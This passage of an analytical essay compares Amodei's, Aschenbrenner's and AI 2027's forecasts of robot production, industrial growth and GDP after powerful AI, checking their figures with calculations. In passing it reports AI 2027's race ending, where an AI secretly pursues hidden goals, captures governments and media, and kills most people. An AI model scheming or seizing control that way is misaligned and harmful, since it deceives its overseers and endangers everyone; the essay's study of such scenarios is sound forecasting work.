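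Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about science, because of complexity and human constraints. He is "somewhat skeptical" that AI could solve the socialist calculation problem, which is how to plan an economy centrally without markets to show what people want and what things cost. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Amodei also suspects that the economy is rather like a chaotic system, and he doesn't think governments should hand economic policy over to an AI even if it could do the job. He mentions a counterargument from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that companies such as Walmart and Uber may be starting to understand consumers better than any decentralized process could.

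This doubt is less of an obstacle to industrial growth than it might seem, because companies run by AI wouldn't need to plan the whole economy. Companies already plan their own factories centrally, and those run by AI could buy steel and sell robots in ordinary markets. Corruption and weak institutions, which Amodei also worries about, would matter more, since they can stop anyone from building the factory.

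Amodei still sees reasons for hope in poor countries. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century, partly because their governments made a few good decisions, such as encouraging exports. He thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match or exceed that. The natural spread of new technologies could add another 10 percentage points, bringing growth to 20% a year. He calls this a "dream scenario" and says it won't happen by default.

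Annual growth of 20% is extraordinary. Coefficient Giving notes that one definition of transformative AI is AI that makes the whole world economy grow by 20–30% a year. Amodei's scenario is more modest because it covers only developing countries, which can grow quickly by adopting what richer countries already have. We can therefore infer little from it about how fast a rich country could grow.

Amodei claims that 20% annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per person in 5 to 10 years. China's GDP per person was $13,303 in 2024, according to the World Bank's *China* page. If sub-Saharan Africa started at his figure of $2,000 and grew 20% a year per person, it would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. So the claim is nearly right for ten years but far too optimistic for five, which would need growth of 46% a year.

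Amodei's 20% is growth in total GDP, however, and the population is growing too. FRED's *Population Growth*, from a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives population growth of 2.44% for sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, which reduces growth per person to about 17%. GDP per person also starts lower than he assumed, at $1,533 in 2024 according to the World Bank's *Sub-Saharan Africa (IDA & IBRD countries)* page.

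| Starting GDP per person | Growth per person | After 5 years | After 10 years | Years to reach $13,303 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 20% | $5,000 | $12,400 | 10.4 |
| $2,000 | 17.1% | $4,400 | $9,700 | 12.0 |
| $1,533 | 20% | $3,800 | $9,500 | 11.9 |
| $1,533 | 17.1% | $3,400 | $7,400 | 13.7 |

The lower starting point shouldn't count too heavily against him. The region's GDP per capita fell from $1,865 in 2022 to $1,533 in 2024, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita*. But its economy grew by 3.6% in 2024, faster than its population, so the fall in dollars that year mostly reflects exchange rates. Currencies in fast-growing poor countries often rise, which would bring the dollar target closer. Even so, about 12 to 14 years is a better estimate than 5 to 10.

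Amodei also says that the same growth would lift much of the rest of the developing world above the current American level. To reach that level of $75,000 per person in ten years, a country would have to start at about $12,100, even with no population growth. China's present income is close to that, but many developing countries are far poorer.

In this scenario, an economy that grows to six times its size in ten years would need many more power stations, roads, houses and factories. Amodei doubts that AI can speed up economic growth as reliably as it can speed up science, but his best case still includes very rapid physical change in the places with the least infrastructure.

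### Factories, robots and rich countries

Because Amodei leaves robotics, manufacturing and energy aside, he doesn't estimate how quickly robots could multiply or what would slow them down. He doesn't forecast GDP in rich countries either. He comes closest in his footnote on Social Security and Medicare, where he adds that gains in productivity growth could be "much larger" than one percentage point a year. He has given growth figures since the essay was published.

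In his discussion of jobs, Amodei says he thinks humans will probably keep an advantage in the physical world for "a significant time". While AI can do only 90% of a job, he expects people to concentrate on the remaining 10% and become more productive. Even after AI is better at everything, people may keep working where AI is expensive or uses different resources. He thinks the human economy may continue to make sense "even a little past" the arrival of powerful AI, but in the long run he expects AI to become so effective and cheap that it no longer does.

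This suggests he expects capable robots to arrive noticeably later than powerful AI, but he doesn't say how much later. A significant time might mean two years or fifteen. His remark is also about who does the work. Even without capable robots, physical output could grow quickly if AI managed human workers well, as Aschenbrenner expects.

Amodei's five limiting factors also leave open whether an industrial explosion would be fast or slow. Factories are probably easier to speed up than living things. Engineers know how a machine works because they designed it, which nobody did for human metabolism. They can also test a robot arm thousands of times in a week, while a drug trial may need months to show any effect. But factories need mines, power lines and heavy equipment, which nobody can copy as cheaply as a computer program.

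### Would AI stop near the human level?

Commenters on LessWrong objected to this gap. One wrote that Amodei seemed to imagine a million AIs, a bit smarter than the smartest humans and perhaps 100 times as fast, throughout the next five to ten years. The commenter argued that AI that can do research would presumably keep improving, and that industry would build more computers and power plants to run it. The commenter wished Amodei had said what would happen to energy and industrial production if people let things go as fast as possible.

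The commenter's own forecast shows how far apart the two views are. If AI beats top human experts in 2027 and people choose maximum speed, the commenter expects energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035. That is 33 doublings in eight years, or about one every three months. This would far exceed the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so most of the power plants would have to be in space. The objection doesn't require such an extreme forecast, since AI could improve greatly and industry could grow a hundredfold without power plants in space.

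Amodei replies in his tenth footnote. He agrees that powerful AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because the marginal returns to intelligence fall and other factors would eventually limit the speed of progress. He told Fridman that people who brought up AI producing a lot of energy were "missing the point", since more energy and smarter AI don't remove the limits he describes.

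This is a fairly good reply for biology. More electricity doesn't make a mouse age faster, and a trial that has to follow patients for a year takes a year. But even here, one commenter asked how Amodei could be confident that nobody would find a way round the bottlenecks, when AI would give each of them many times more thought than our whole civilization has ever given any topic. Another argued, like Aschenbrenner, that robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold.

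The reply works less well for industry. Factories need energy and robots, so producing more of them removes some of the limits on producing anything else. An estimate of how fast factories could multiply has to include that cycle, which Amodei sets aside.

He may also think that society would not allow a much faster pace. In his second footnote, he predicts that a minority of readers will find his forecast "pretty tame", but says that tame is good because people can handle only so much change at once. He thinks his pace is probably near the limit of what society can absorb "without extreme turbulence".

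An Anthropic employee in the discussion took this to mean that things could plausibly go much faster, but that humanity probably won't want them to. The employee suggested that a country with a secure lead might see no reason to hurry, that AI systems might advise caution, or that working out how to control much smarter AI might take a long time. Zoning rules and slow experiments might also hold back an AI that obeyed the law. But the employee, who claimed no special knowledge of Amodei's views, gave odds of 50–60% to far stranger outcomes within a decade of powerful AI, such as copying human minds into computers.

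Critics replied that a deliberate slowdown would need unprecedented international coordination, because the technology would be extremely valuable and militarily useful. Another commenter found a slowdown hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that powerful market forces drive AI. If those forces are strong enough to make AI inevitable, it isn't clear why they would weaken just as AI became most profitable.

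Amodei doesn't say how much of his five to ten years comes from the time experiments take and how much from the pace of change people would tolerate. The split matters a lot for factories, because a government that cared less about disruption could let companies build robots as fast as they could, even though it couldn't make cells grow faster.

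## AI 2027 (April 2025): robot factories within a year of superintelligence

*AI 2027* estimates how fast robots could multiply, which Amodei does not. It gives a monthly robot output, a doubling time for the economy that makes the robots, and dates by which that economy outgrows its first factory zones and spreads across the ocean. Readers can check most of these figures with short calculations.

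### The build-up in the two endings

AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of company executives and government officials decides whether OpenBrain should keep using an AI that may be working against the company. In the race ending, the committee votes to carry on. In the slowdown ending, it votes to slow down, and OpenBrain goes back to a weaker AI whose reasoning people can read.

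| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Special economic zones (SEZs) for robot factories | around mid-2028 | announced February 2028 |
| A million robots a month | by the end of 2028 | projected for mid-2028 |
| 2029 | the zones are overcrowded, and new ones open around the world late in the year | robots are commonplace, and there is fusion power |
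| 2030 | the robot economy fills the zones and large parts of the ocean | rockets launch, and people begin to settle the solar system |
| 2035 | trillions of tons of planetary material circle the Sun as satellites | not described |

Despite its name, the slowdown ending has robots arriving sooner. The United States and China announce their zones two months before superintelligence, when OpenBrain's AI is already better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Production would reach a million a month about three months after superintelligence, compared with twelve in the race ending. *AI 2027* never confirms that the factories met this projection, but it does say that robots and factories were still growing exponentially in October. The two endings are closer if we count from the opening of the zones, which gives about six months in one and four or five in the other. The committee's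 vote delays superintelligence by four months and doesn't delay the factories at all. (The team later wrote a scenario with a much longer delay, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.)

In the race ending, the AI secretly pursues its own goals, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people have become an obstacle to its expansion. In the slowdown ending, the AI does what its owners want, but the factories grow much the same way during 2028, so readers who find the takeover implausible can still take the factory forecast seriously.

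### Why superintelligence comes before the factories

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's prose, distinguishes bottlenecks that slow AI research, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that slow the automation of the economy, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. Someone who takes both kinds seriously will expect gradual change over decades, in which slightly better AI automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and the extra chips help produce slightly better AI.

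*AI 2027* acknowledges the bottlenecks to automation but argues that those on AI research are much weaker. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and Alexander attributes about half of AI's progress since 2020 to them. If algorithms improved ten times as fast while computing power grew at its usual rate, AI as a whole would improve about five times as fast.

The usual objection is that computing power for experiments is scarce, which Aschenbrenner also allows for. Alexander partly accepts this, but he thinks AI researchers who think faster would still get more done with the same chips. The human researchers the team surveyed mostly agreed that AI help would speed them up somewhat. Alexander expects many such gains to compound until superintelligence arrives in about a year. Because the speedup those researchers expected is modest, his forecast depends a lot on how strongly the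 gains compound.

If he is right, the first superintelligences will be in data centres while the rest of the world looks much as it did before. *The industrial explosion* also predicts that industry will take off after AI research, and more slowly. In *AI 2027*, this order makes the first months of factory growth especially fast, because the AI has a whole existing economy to reorganize.

If computing power limits AI research more than the team thinks, companies would have to build many more chip plants and power stations before they reached superintelligence. Superintelligence would then come later, but robots might already be common by that time, so the wait between the two could be shorter.

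### From car plants to robot factories

OpenBrain begins by acquiring car factories. In the slowdown ending, it is worth $10 trillion by February 2028, so a fraction of a percent of its shares (half a percent is $50 billion) would pay for all the factories it needs. The factories' owners also expect large profits and want the new designs. Alexander points out that in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American car companies combined, excluding Tesla.

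The AI designs the robots at superhuman speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that it still needs real-world experiments, but far fewer than human engineers would. It has excellent simulations and can learn from the large fleets of robots that they expect companies such as Tesla to have built by 2027.

In AI 2027, people do most of the early physical work. The AI watches them through cameras and tells them, through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, exactly how to install each piece of equipment. Other copies of the AI call every supplier to track the parts. Workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere come to the zones for very high pay. So, as in Aschenbrenner's account, the work can start before good robots exist, and a shortage of experienced managers doesn't hold it up.

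The first robots then help build newer factories and laboratories, which make more and better robots, and so on. Some of the new capacity makes consumer goods and weapons, but most of it goes into building more capacity. The robot economy buys materials and energy from the human economy until the two are about the same size. By then the robot economy has to supply itself, so its factories make mining robots and solar panels in advance.

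In the zones, governments waive ordinary regulations and an AI acts as central planner. Alexander considers them a natural solution when superintelligences exist but the economy is unchanged, since AI-run factories could go on any spare land, even a desert. He admits that zones can't do everything at first, because the existing car plants are in ordinary cities such as Detroit. A small zone might cover a few blocks there, though.

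While the zones are small, the AI can rely on market prices, as any company does. Once the robot economy is as large as the human one, its purchases would largely set those prices, and the AI would have to work out more for itself, which *AI 2027* assumes it can do.

In both endings, governments allow this mainly because of military competition between the United States and China. Alexander adds that superintelligences would probably be very persuasive. He also says that if full automation brought growth of 50% a year and half-hearted automation only 25%, no country could hold back for long while its rival went ahead.

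### From 100,000 robots a month to a million

According to *AI 2027*, the United States makes about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might give 100,000 robots a month. This assumes a factory can make one robot in place of each car. In its scenario, production of all the new kinds of robot then reaches a million a month by mid-2028.

That is a tenfold rise, or about 3.3 doublings, in the four or five months after February, so production would have to double every five to seven weeks. But *AI 2027* also says that the economy inside the zones would double in about a year if it were truly autonomous, and at that rate a tenfold rise would take about 3.3 years.

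The two figures can both be right because they measure different things. The one-year figure is for how fast a complete economy, including its mines and power plants, could copy itself. Production of a single good can grow much faster for a while, as existing factories switch over to it. If ten of a hundred car plants make robots and the other ninety convert, robot production rises tenfold without any new plants. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect trade with the human economy to have a huge effect early on, when the zones are small and there is plenty of equipment to buy and strip for parts. Growth has to slow down once most of the suitable factories have switched.

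At one robot per car, making a million robots a month would take every car plant in the United States, or many plants in other countries and industries. Far fewer plants would be enough if each could make several robots in place of one car. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that a converted plant would process about the same weight of material as before. A car weighs about two tons and a humanoid robot perhaps 100 kilograms, so a plant could make 20 robots in place of each car. A tenth of the American car industry would then produce two million robots a month. Commenters on LessWrong objected that robots have many more motors and joints for their weight than cars, and Todd agreed that halving the estimate, to a million a month, would be reasonable.

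An estimate based on floor space is much lower. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that a humanoid robot factory can make about 0.09 robots per square foot per year. Car plants make about 0.1 cars per square foot. At that rate, a tenth of the American car industry would make only 90,000 robots a month. However, the robot figure comes from one small factory's production target, which Denain and Rivière reduced by 40% because it seemed optimistic, and a superintelligence might lay out a factory much better. The scenario's first figure of 100,000 is therefore cautious. A million is possible without converting the whole industry, but only if robots turn out to be much quicker to make than cars.

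The figure of a million also depends on what counts as a robot. It includes humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialized assembly-line equipment, and many of them can't move around. A car plant would need little conversion to make autonomous vehicles. Under a loose enough definition, the world already makes more than two million robots a month, mostly robot vacuum cleaners.

A million humanoids a month would be a much bigger change. If each could do a person's job for 20 hours a day, one year's production would supply as many working hours as 42 million full-time workers, about a quarter of the American labour force. Even so, the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* says that in May 2028 there aren't enough robots to take everyone's job.

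### The wartime comparison

The main precedent for such a quick conversion is the Second World War, when American car makers switched to aircraft and tanks. Alexander's example is Willow Run, a factory that was producing a bomber every hour three years after the government asked Ford to build it. The project had almost unlimited money, strong government support, talented managers and Ford's experience building and staffing factories.

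*AI 2027* assumes that conversion would go about five times as fast with a million superintelligences in charge. Alexander describes it as taking one year instead of three, which is only a threefold speed-up, and is sceptical even of that. He adds that his co-authors have researched the question carefully and that he can object only from "vague heuristics".

We can test the fivefold figure against the rest of the scenario. Denain and Rivière give yearly output growth for several wartime mobilizations, so we can calculate how long a tenfold rise would take.

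| Product | Growth in output per year | Time to grow tenfold | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| American synthetic rubber | 4.65 times | 18 months | 3.6 months |
| American tanks | 4.47 times | 18 months | 3.7 months |
| American fighter planes | 2.8 times | 27 months | 5.4 months |
| Soviet tanks | 1.91 times | 43 months | 8.5 months |

The American cases would produce about the same tenfold rise in four or five months if they ran five times faster. The scenario is therefore consistent only if a fivefold speed-up is realistic.

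Much of the time in a large project goes on planning, waiting for decisions, and fixing mistakes, and an AI that directed every worker and supplier might save most of that. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention a claim by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. They take this with "a massive grain of salt", and say they would have predicted much faster growth if they had taken it at face value.

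But some of the work takes time however well it is managed. Denain and Rivière find that an American car plant needs six to ten months for a full refit. Suppose a refit takes ten months, three of them spent on unavoidable physical work such as making and shipping heavy machines. Even if the AI eliminated all the other work, the refit would be only 3.3 times as fast. For a fivefold speed-up, the unavoidable work must take less than two months. Wartime factories also already had money and political support, so a superintelligence couldn't save time by supplying those.

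The AI might be able to choose designs that avoid the slowest steps. Kokotajlo argued in the LessWrong discussion that humanoid robots use roughly the same kinds of parts as electric cars, and don't need the giant casting press that some car plants use. He thought the first robots could be fairly crude, since one that has to stay plugged in and wears out after a year could still do factory work.

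Parts could also limit production. Denain and Rivière think the tightest constraint is on precision reducers, the gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Present supply would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, so a million a month would require 24 times as many reducers. They think suppliers could expand 10 to 30 times if demand suddenly became enormous. Assuming ordinary human management and a surge in demand at the end of 2027, they think production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible by the end of 2030. In *AI 2027*, production reaches an annual rate of 12 million robots of all kinds in only one year. If they were all humanoids, superintelligence would have to speed up the process by rather more than three times, and by less if many of them were simpler machines. I think a million a month is therefore ambitious but not absurd.

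In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo guessed that production would reach about a billion humanoids a year within roughly a year of superintelligence, around 80 times the rate in the scenario.

### A factory's weight in cars

Once the suitable plants have switched over, growth depends on how quickly the robot economy can copy itself. The argument for a one-year doubling starts from Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which makes 750,000 cars a year, or 1.5 million tons of cars at two tons each. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the factory's own weight from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. The factory has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 600,000 tons and make its own weight in cars in about five months. They conclude that a fully robotic economy run by superintelligences could perhaps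 reproduce itself in less than a year.

However, a car factory mostly assembles things that other people have made. Its steel, batteries and chips come from other plants, which depend on mines and power stations, and the calculation leaves all of these out. An economy that has to copy itself must copy them too. It also can't reinvest everything, since some of its output goes to weapons and consumers. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

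doubling time = 0.69 × W / (s × Y)

W is the weight of everything needed for production, Y is the weight of goods made each year, and s is the share of those goods that goes into new capacity. The formula assumes that new capacity works immediately and never wears out. The table uses the Shanghai factory's 1.5 million tons a year for Y. The larger value of W and the 60% share are only illustrations.

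| Weight of everything needed | All output reinvested | 60% reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million tons (the factory alone) | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 million tons (five times as much) | 17 months | 28 months |

With 60% reinvested, a one-year doubling would require the whole supply chain, including the factory, to weigh at most about 2.2 times as much as the factory alone. *AI 2027* doesn't estimate that weight. Machine tools may also be much harder to make per ton than cars, though superintelligent designers might manage with lighter factories. The calculation shows that a one-year doubling is physically conceivable, but not that it is likely.

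Wear slows growth further. If production doubles every year, half of all new robots replace old ones when robots last one year, and an eighth do when they last three.

*AI 2027* also points out that insects and plants can double in weeks, and suggests that an advanced robot economy might eventually grow as fast, or even as fast as algae that double twice a day. Living things are in one respect a better comparison than a car factory, because they gather their own raw materials. But they show only that physics allows such fast copying, not how long engineers would need to achieve it.

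### Raw materials and growth after 2028

All of these doubling times assume that the robots don't run out of raw materials, and Kokotajlo and Lifland don't think they would. Human mines would supply the robots at first, and by the time they needed more, millions of superintelligences would have found new deposits and invented better ways to extract metal from ore. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine robots mining the seabed, for example.

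One estimate in the LessWrong discussion was that building a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's present lithium production for batteries. At the same amount per robot, a million robots a month would need only about an eighth of present production, so reaching that rate wouldn't depend on new mines. If robot production then doubled every year, it would take all the lithium the world now mines after three years, so that growth would depend on new mines.

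In the race ending, the robot economy grows much faster in those years than a one-year doubling time would allow. If factories made a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and production doubled over the next year, they would make about 17 million robots in 2029. That is roughly one for every 500 people on Earth, too few to overcrowd the zones and cover large parts of the ocean by early 2030. To make a billion robots in 2029, production would have to double about every 40 days. Robots could also become larger and more capable, so their number is an imperfect measure, but the race ending clearly requires either far more trade with the human economy or much better factories by 2029.

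*AI 2027* says that economic growth in its story accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 32, over a few years. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, so at that rate it would double about every 7.6 months and triple every year. This is somewhat faster than the one-year doubling, as we would expect if trade and better designs help, but still too slow for the race ending's version of 2030.

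### The limits that remain

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the superintelligent AI designs robots faster than anyone can build them because "the bottleneck is physical". Someone has to buy and assemble equipment, make the robots and transport them. Even in May 2028, when the new robots match human dexterity for most movements, the Pentagon gets them first because there are so few.

Medicine is slower still. In mid-2028 of the race ending, new drugs arrive every week and go through the US Food and Drug Administration at a speed that is unprecedented "but still excruciatingly slow". This is partly a political choice, since governments waive the rules for factories in the zones but not for drugs because both countries urgently want weapons. Even so, most diseases have cures by the end of 2029, two years after superintelligence. That is far sooner than Amodei expects, and it leaves little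 time for trials that must follow patients for years.

Public opposition has much less effect. In the slowdown ending, most Americans in early 2028 want AI development to stop, but the zones open anyway. In the race ending, *AI 2027* says people would normally resist the pollution from the robot economy, but by 2030 the AI has captured governments and the media. Unlike the first million robots a month, the later part of that ending therefore depends on the takeover, without which people living near the factories could still vote against them or take them to court.

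### Footnote 61

*AI 2027* responds directly to Amodei only in footnote 61, on a passage set in May 2027. In that passage, officials struggle to take superintelligence seriously, partly because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo and Lifland call *Machines of Loving Grace* "commendable", but note that Amodei tries to avoid "sci-fi baggage" and tells people who expect even wilder progress to "touch grass", internet slang for getting back in touch with reality. They expect important people to be saying similar things when the country of geniuses in a datacenter exists.

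AI 2027 argues in a footnote that many things that sounded like science fiction have become real over the past decade, and that people's sense of what is reasonable has shifted only enough to stay slightly ahead of what already exists. If so, a forecast that sounds sensible could still be much too slow. But some forecasts sound like science fiction because they are wrong, so this argument is no reason to prefer one pace to another. In the same footnote, AI 2027 says that Amodei predicts a century of "technological progress" in a decade, although he makes that claim only about biology and medicine.

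The footnote doesn't discuss his five limiting factors. AI 2027 comes closest to a reply in its material on wartime factories and doubling times, where it accepts that the physical world slows AI down but puts the delay for robot factories at months.

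## Why the three forecasts differ

The three forecasts have different starting points, so they are easier to compare when measured from the same event. The best event to use is the arrival of roughly what Amodei calls powerful AI, because he defines it carefully and the other two forecasts include a similar stage.

### One clock for all three

In *AI 2027*, the starting point is June 2027, when OpenBrain has its "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The closest equivalent in *Situational Awareness* is the point at which AI can do all AI research by itself, which Aschenbrenner expects in 2027 or 2028. He thinks superintelligence could follow within about a year, and robots that build factories a few years after that.

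The table uses the race ending of *AI 2027* because it covers more years than the slowdown ending. Italics mark timing inferred where the source gives no date. A year in brackets dates an event that falls between two rows.

| | Years after powerful AI | Amodei | Situational Awareness | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Science** | 1 | less than a century of progress in biology | a decade of progress in AI algorithms | new inventions and drugs every week |
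| | 2 | not stated | not stated | cures for most diseases (2.5) |
| | 5 | 50–100 years of progress in biology, at the earliest | *most fields moving about ten times as fast* | not stated |
| | 10 | the same, at the latest | *about a century of progress in technology* | laboratories and particle colliders across the Earth (8) |
| **Factories and robots** | 1 | not stated | *people still run the factories* | first zones for robot factories |
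| | 2 | not stated | *AI directs human factory workers* | over a million robots a month |
| | 5 | not stated | *robots build and run factories* | factories spread over prairies and icecaps (3) |
| | 10 | not stated | *industrial explosion well under way* | trillions of tons of satellites around the Sun (8) |
| **GDP** | 1 | not stated | not stated | "stratospheric" growth, no figure |
| | 2 | not stated | not stated | growth rising about 30-fold over a few years |
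| | 5 | at best 20% a year in poor countries; rich countries not stated | *30% a year or more* | not stated |
| | 10 | the same | *30% a year or more* | not stated |
| **Human work** | 1 | people still useful, especially for physical work | *most jobs outside AI research much as before* | many people lose their jobs; builders in the zones earn very high pay |
| | 2 | not stated | *people do physical work under AI direction* | almost everyone obsolete (2.5) |
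| | 5 | not stated | *robots do most work, except where laws or preferences protect people* | almost everyone dead (3) |
| | 10 | not stated | not stated | the same |

Machines of Loving Grace makes no forecast for more than half of the rows in the table, including all those on factories. Part of its apparent disagreement with the other two is therefore only a missing forecast.

*AI 2027* looks faster when measured from superintelligence instead of powerful AI, because superintelligence is a higher threshold and arrives later. In the race ending, robot production reaches a million a month 18 months after powerful AI but only 12 months after superintelligence. In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives ten months after powerful AI instead of six, so an interval of about 13 months from powerful AI is only about three months from superintelligence.

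June 2027 may also be too early a starting point. The company doesn't have an AI that can quickly teach itself to beat top experts in other fields until November. If Amodei's definition requires that ability, the count starts in November, and production reaches a million robots a month 13 months later.

The speed of AI progress makes a bigger difference. *AI 2027* says AI could plausibly improve about five times more slowly than in its story. The six months between powerful AI and superintelligence would then become two and a half years. If the factories still took another year, production would reach a million robots a month three and a half years after powerful AI. That would be close to Aschenbrenner's timing and still sooner than Amodei's five to ten years.

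### Agreement about science, disagreement about production

In all three forecasts, science speeds up about tenfold or more. Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, which could mean 5 to 20 times the present speed, but he bases this on the most important discoveries coming at least ten times as often. Aschenbrenner expects about the same speedup across technology as a whole.

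*AI 2027* predicts even faster progress. In its scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 10 times as fast in June 2027 and about 50 times as fast by September. Most diseases have cures two and a half years after powerful AI arrives. If those cures would take a century of ordinary research, as Amodei's list of cures suggests, medicine would be advancing about 40 times as fast as it does now. The forecasts therefore disagree about medicine, but much less than they do about factories.

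All three forecasts also assume that physical work takes time. *Situational Awareness* calls testing robots in the physical world "fundamentally slower" than testing them in simulation, and *AI 2027* gives a superintelligence a year to build up robot production. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues against people who expect AI to transform the world in "seconds or days", but neither of the other two forecasts predicts this. The physical limits he describes would count against them only if factories needed more time than they allow.

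The forecasts differ most on production. *AI 2027* forecasts more than a million new robots a month two years after powerful AI, while Aschenbrenner probably expects people to be working in factories under AI direction at that point. Amodei says only that people will probably keep an advantage in the physical world for "a significant time". In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, new robots match human dexterity for most movements after 11 months. If Amodei means two years, he is close to both of the others, but if he means ten, he disagrees with both.

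### Five assumptions about production

**How far AI improves beyond top humans.** In *AI 2027*, by November 2027 the gap in AI research ability between each copy of OpenBrain's AI and the best human researcher is twice the gap between that researcher and a typical OpenBrain scientist. *Situational Awareness* compares people to high-school students stuck on Newtonian physics while superintelligence explores quantum mechanics.

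Machines of Loving Grace also expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but it expects other limits to make further gains in intelligence matter less and less. So the forecasts differ mainly in how useful they expect the extra intelligence to be. In a factory, a better design saves time if people are waiting for the design, but not much if they are waiting for a furnace.

The forecasts differ on how soon robots will match the dexterity of human hands. *Situational Awareness* expects AI to solve this after a few years, and *AI 2027* expects it after about a year. *Machines of Loving Grace* doesn't say when robots would be good enough to replace people.

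A shortage of workers stops today's factories from multiplying. In a footnote to Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that investors can keep building, but each new factory produces less than the last while the labour force stays about the same size. Robots would remove that limit only if they could do all the work.

The word "all" matters because, as Aschenbrenner accepts, if AI automates 70% of something, the other 30% soon becomes the bottleneck. He thinks AI research can escape this because it is one small part of the economy, which AI could automate completely while people still did other jobs, such as cutting hair. A robot economy would have to automate mining, smelting, construction, repairs and many other jobs. The assumption about robots is therefore more demanding than his assumption about AI researchers, although he expects superintelligence to be doing the work by then.

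**Whether AI can plan production centrally.** In the special economic zones of *AI 2027*, AI is the central planner. Amodei doubts that AI could plan a whole economy and thinks people have to manage it "in a mostly decentralized manner". Aschenbrenner describes AI directing factories but doesn't discuss planning an economy.

This apparent contradiction probably doesn't affect production much. If central planning failed, AI-run companies could trade with each other instead. Amodei mentions "a capitalist economy of AI systems" as one possible future. That economy might waste more than a perfectly planned one, but it could still build factories quickly.

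The forecasts differ partly in whether they assume that governments will waive their rules. *AI 2027* assumes that they will. *Situational Awareness* claims only that an industrial explosion would happen wherever people removed the barriers they had created.

Amodei thinks people usually end up adopting technologies they can choose for themselves, such as medicines and phones, but that politics can hold back those that need a collective decision, such as nuclear power. A zone full of robot factories needs a political decision, so by this reasoning it should meet more resistance than a new drug.

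But Amodei suggests new jurisdictions for clinical trials, which would be a bit like special economic zones for medicine. He also wants a coalition of democracies to scale up AI quickly and use it to achieve "robust military superiority". In *AI 2027*, this kind of goal persuades governments to open special economic zones. Amodei doesn't discuss how pursuing it would affect factories.

The zones in the race ending also outlast the reason for creating them. The United States and China agree to end their arms buildup in 2029, but new zones open around the world later that year. *AI 2027* explains that people are easily persuaded to accept them because early investors are now trillionaires. Profit could replace fear as a reason to build, but by then the AI has also captured the political institutions, so we can't tell from the scenario whether profit would be enough in a country where opponents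 could still win an election.

**Growth depends on whether owners reinvest the output or people consume it.** In *AI 2027*, most of the new manufacturing capacity goes to building more capacity, a higher share than even China invests. Small differences in this share compound over time. Suppose growth is proportional to the share of output reinvested, and capacity doubles every year when that share is 60%. At 40%, capacity would double every year and a half, and at 20%, every three years. After ten years, it would have grown about 1,000-fold at 60%, 100-fold at 40% and 10-fold at 20%.

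Situational Awareness also describes factories that build more factories. However, military production is Aschenbrenner's main example of an industry where competition might force governments to remove barriers, and weapons can't be used to build factories. If a government used most of its new output to make billions of drones, its industry would grow more slowly than his example of robot factories covering Nevada suggests.

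Amodei gives no figure for investment. He writes mostly about things people would receive, such as better health, more food and higher incomes in poor countries. He may expect people to consume more of the output, or he may just have found these benefits more interesting. Consumption and investment also compete less once an economy is huge. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, people receive an "incredibly luxurious" basic income in 2029 while the factories keep spreading.

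### Exchanging the assumptions

We can test how much these assumptions matter by moving them from one forecast to another. Suppose Amodei's powerful AI never becomes much smarter but has the robot designs and special economic zones of *AI 2027*. It would be worse than a superintelligence at organizing the conversion of car plants, but it should be at least as good as the people who ran American war production, and it would have similar government support.

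Wartime manufacturers took 18 to 27 months to increase output tenfold, whereas robot production in *AI 2027* grows tenfold in about five months. At the wartime pace, production would reach a million robots a month one to two years later than in the race ending, or around three years after powerful AI. This estimate is rough because robots differ from tanks and some of their parts may be harder to make in large numbers. It would still leave several years in Amodei's window for the factories to multiply further.

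Amodei's forecast for biology would hardly change, because cells would still take as long to grow. So the same AI could speed up medicine only moderately and still lead to an enormous number of factories. His forecast seems the slowest of the three partly because he chose a subject where waiting is hard to avoid.

The *AI 2027* team appears to agree that fast growth doesn't require superintelligence. In their later scenario, *Plan A*, governments pause AI in the mid-2030s at a level that beats top human experts. In a post about a podcast episode on the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox describe this AI as like humans but cheaper and faster, with a population that doubles once or twice a year. By 2032–33, GDP is growing by about 85% a year, doubling every 13 or 14 months. Countries have to cap growth at one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs. *Plan A* suggests that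 the team would expect an industrial explosion even if AI improved no further than Amodei's definition requires, though it isn't independent evidence for *AI 2027*, since the same group wrote both.

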